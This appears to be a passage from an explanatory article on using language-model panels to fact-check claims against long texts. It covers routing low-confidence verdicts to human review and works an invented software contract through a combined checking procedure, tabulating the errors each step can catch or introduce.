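The simplest way to select cases for human review is to choose those on which the models report low confidence. Xu held back the panel's verdicts when its average confidence was below 0.90. The published rates imply that, of the 113 verdicts that took a side, this held back 18 wrong ones and 13 right ones and let through another 17 wrong ones. A person would have had to review 31 cases to correct at most 18 errors. The experiment had no human reviewer, so it does not show how many of the 18 a person would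 have corrected.

### One claim through a combined procedure

An invented contract for a software service contains these clauses, several pages apart:

> 1. "Minimum Term" means the first twelve months of this Agreement.
>
> 3. The Customer may end this Agreement by giving thirty days' written notice.
>
> 11. Despite clause 3, the Customer shall not end this Agreement during the Minimum Term unless the Supplier has increased the Fee.
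>
> 16. Each January the Supplier shall adjust the Fee in line with inflation.

The claim is that the Customer may end the Agreement in its eighth month by emailing thirty days' notice if the Fee has already risen with inflation. The procedure below combines the remedies, which the researchers tested separately or not at all.

| Step | Result for this claim | Error it can catch | Error it can introduce |
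|---|---|---|---|
| Split the claim | One part concerns the right to end the contract, the other the use of email. | A true part hiding an unsupported one | Erroneous inference, if the model drops the words "with inflation" |
| Check each passage | Clause 3 appears to support the right to end the contract. | A clause overlooked in the middle of a long text | False acceptance, if the procedure stops at clause 3 |
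| Check the whole contract | Clause 11 restricts clause 3, and clause 1 shows that the eighth month is within the restriction. | An overlooked exception or definition | Nit-picking, because a full reading offers more grounds for an objection |
| Require quotations | The model quotes all four clauses, and software confirms the wording. | A right recalled from other contracts | False rejection of the part about email, which no clause mentions |
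| State the missing assumption | An email counts as written notice. | Nit-picking over the word "written" | False acceptance, if an overlooked clause requires notice by post |
| List the readings | "Increased the Fee" may or may not include the yearly adjustment. | A silent choice between the two meanings | False ambiguity, if the model invents a reading that nobody would defend |

The words "Despite clause 3" resolve the apparent conflict between clauses 3 and 11 by establishing which one prevails, so the label "conflicting" would be wrong here. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reserves that label for cases with evidence on both sides and nothing to resolve it.

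The remaining doubt is about clause 16. If any rise in the Fee counts as an increase, the Customer may leave. If only a rise beyond the automatic adjustment counts, clause 11 forbids it. The label also depends on the standard, because a strict reader would not assume that an email is written notice:

| Meaning of "increased the Fee" | Ordinary standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise | Entailment | Not mentioned |
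| Only a rise beyond inflation | Contradiction | Contradiction |

The procedure should pass this table and the four quotations to a person. The Customer could avoid the question about email by sending a letter, but would still need to settle what clause 11 means with the Supplier or a lawyer before relying on it.
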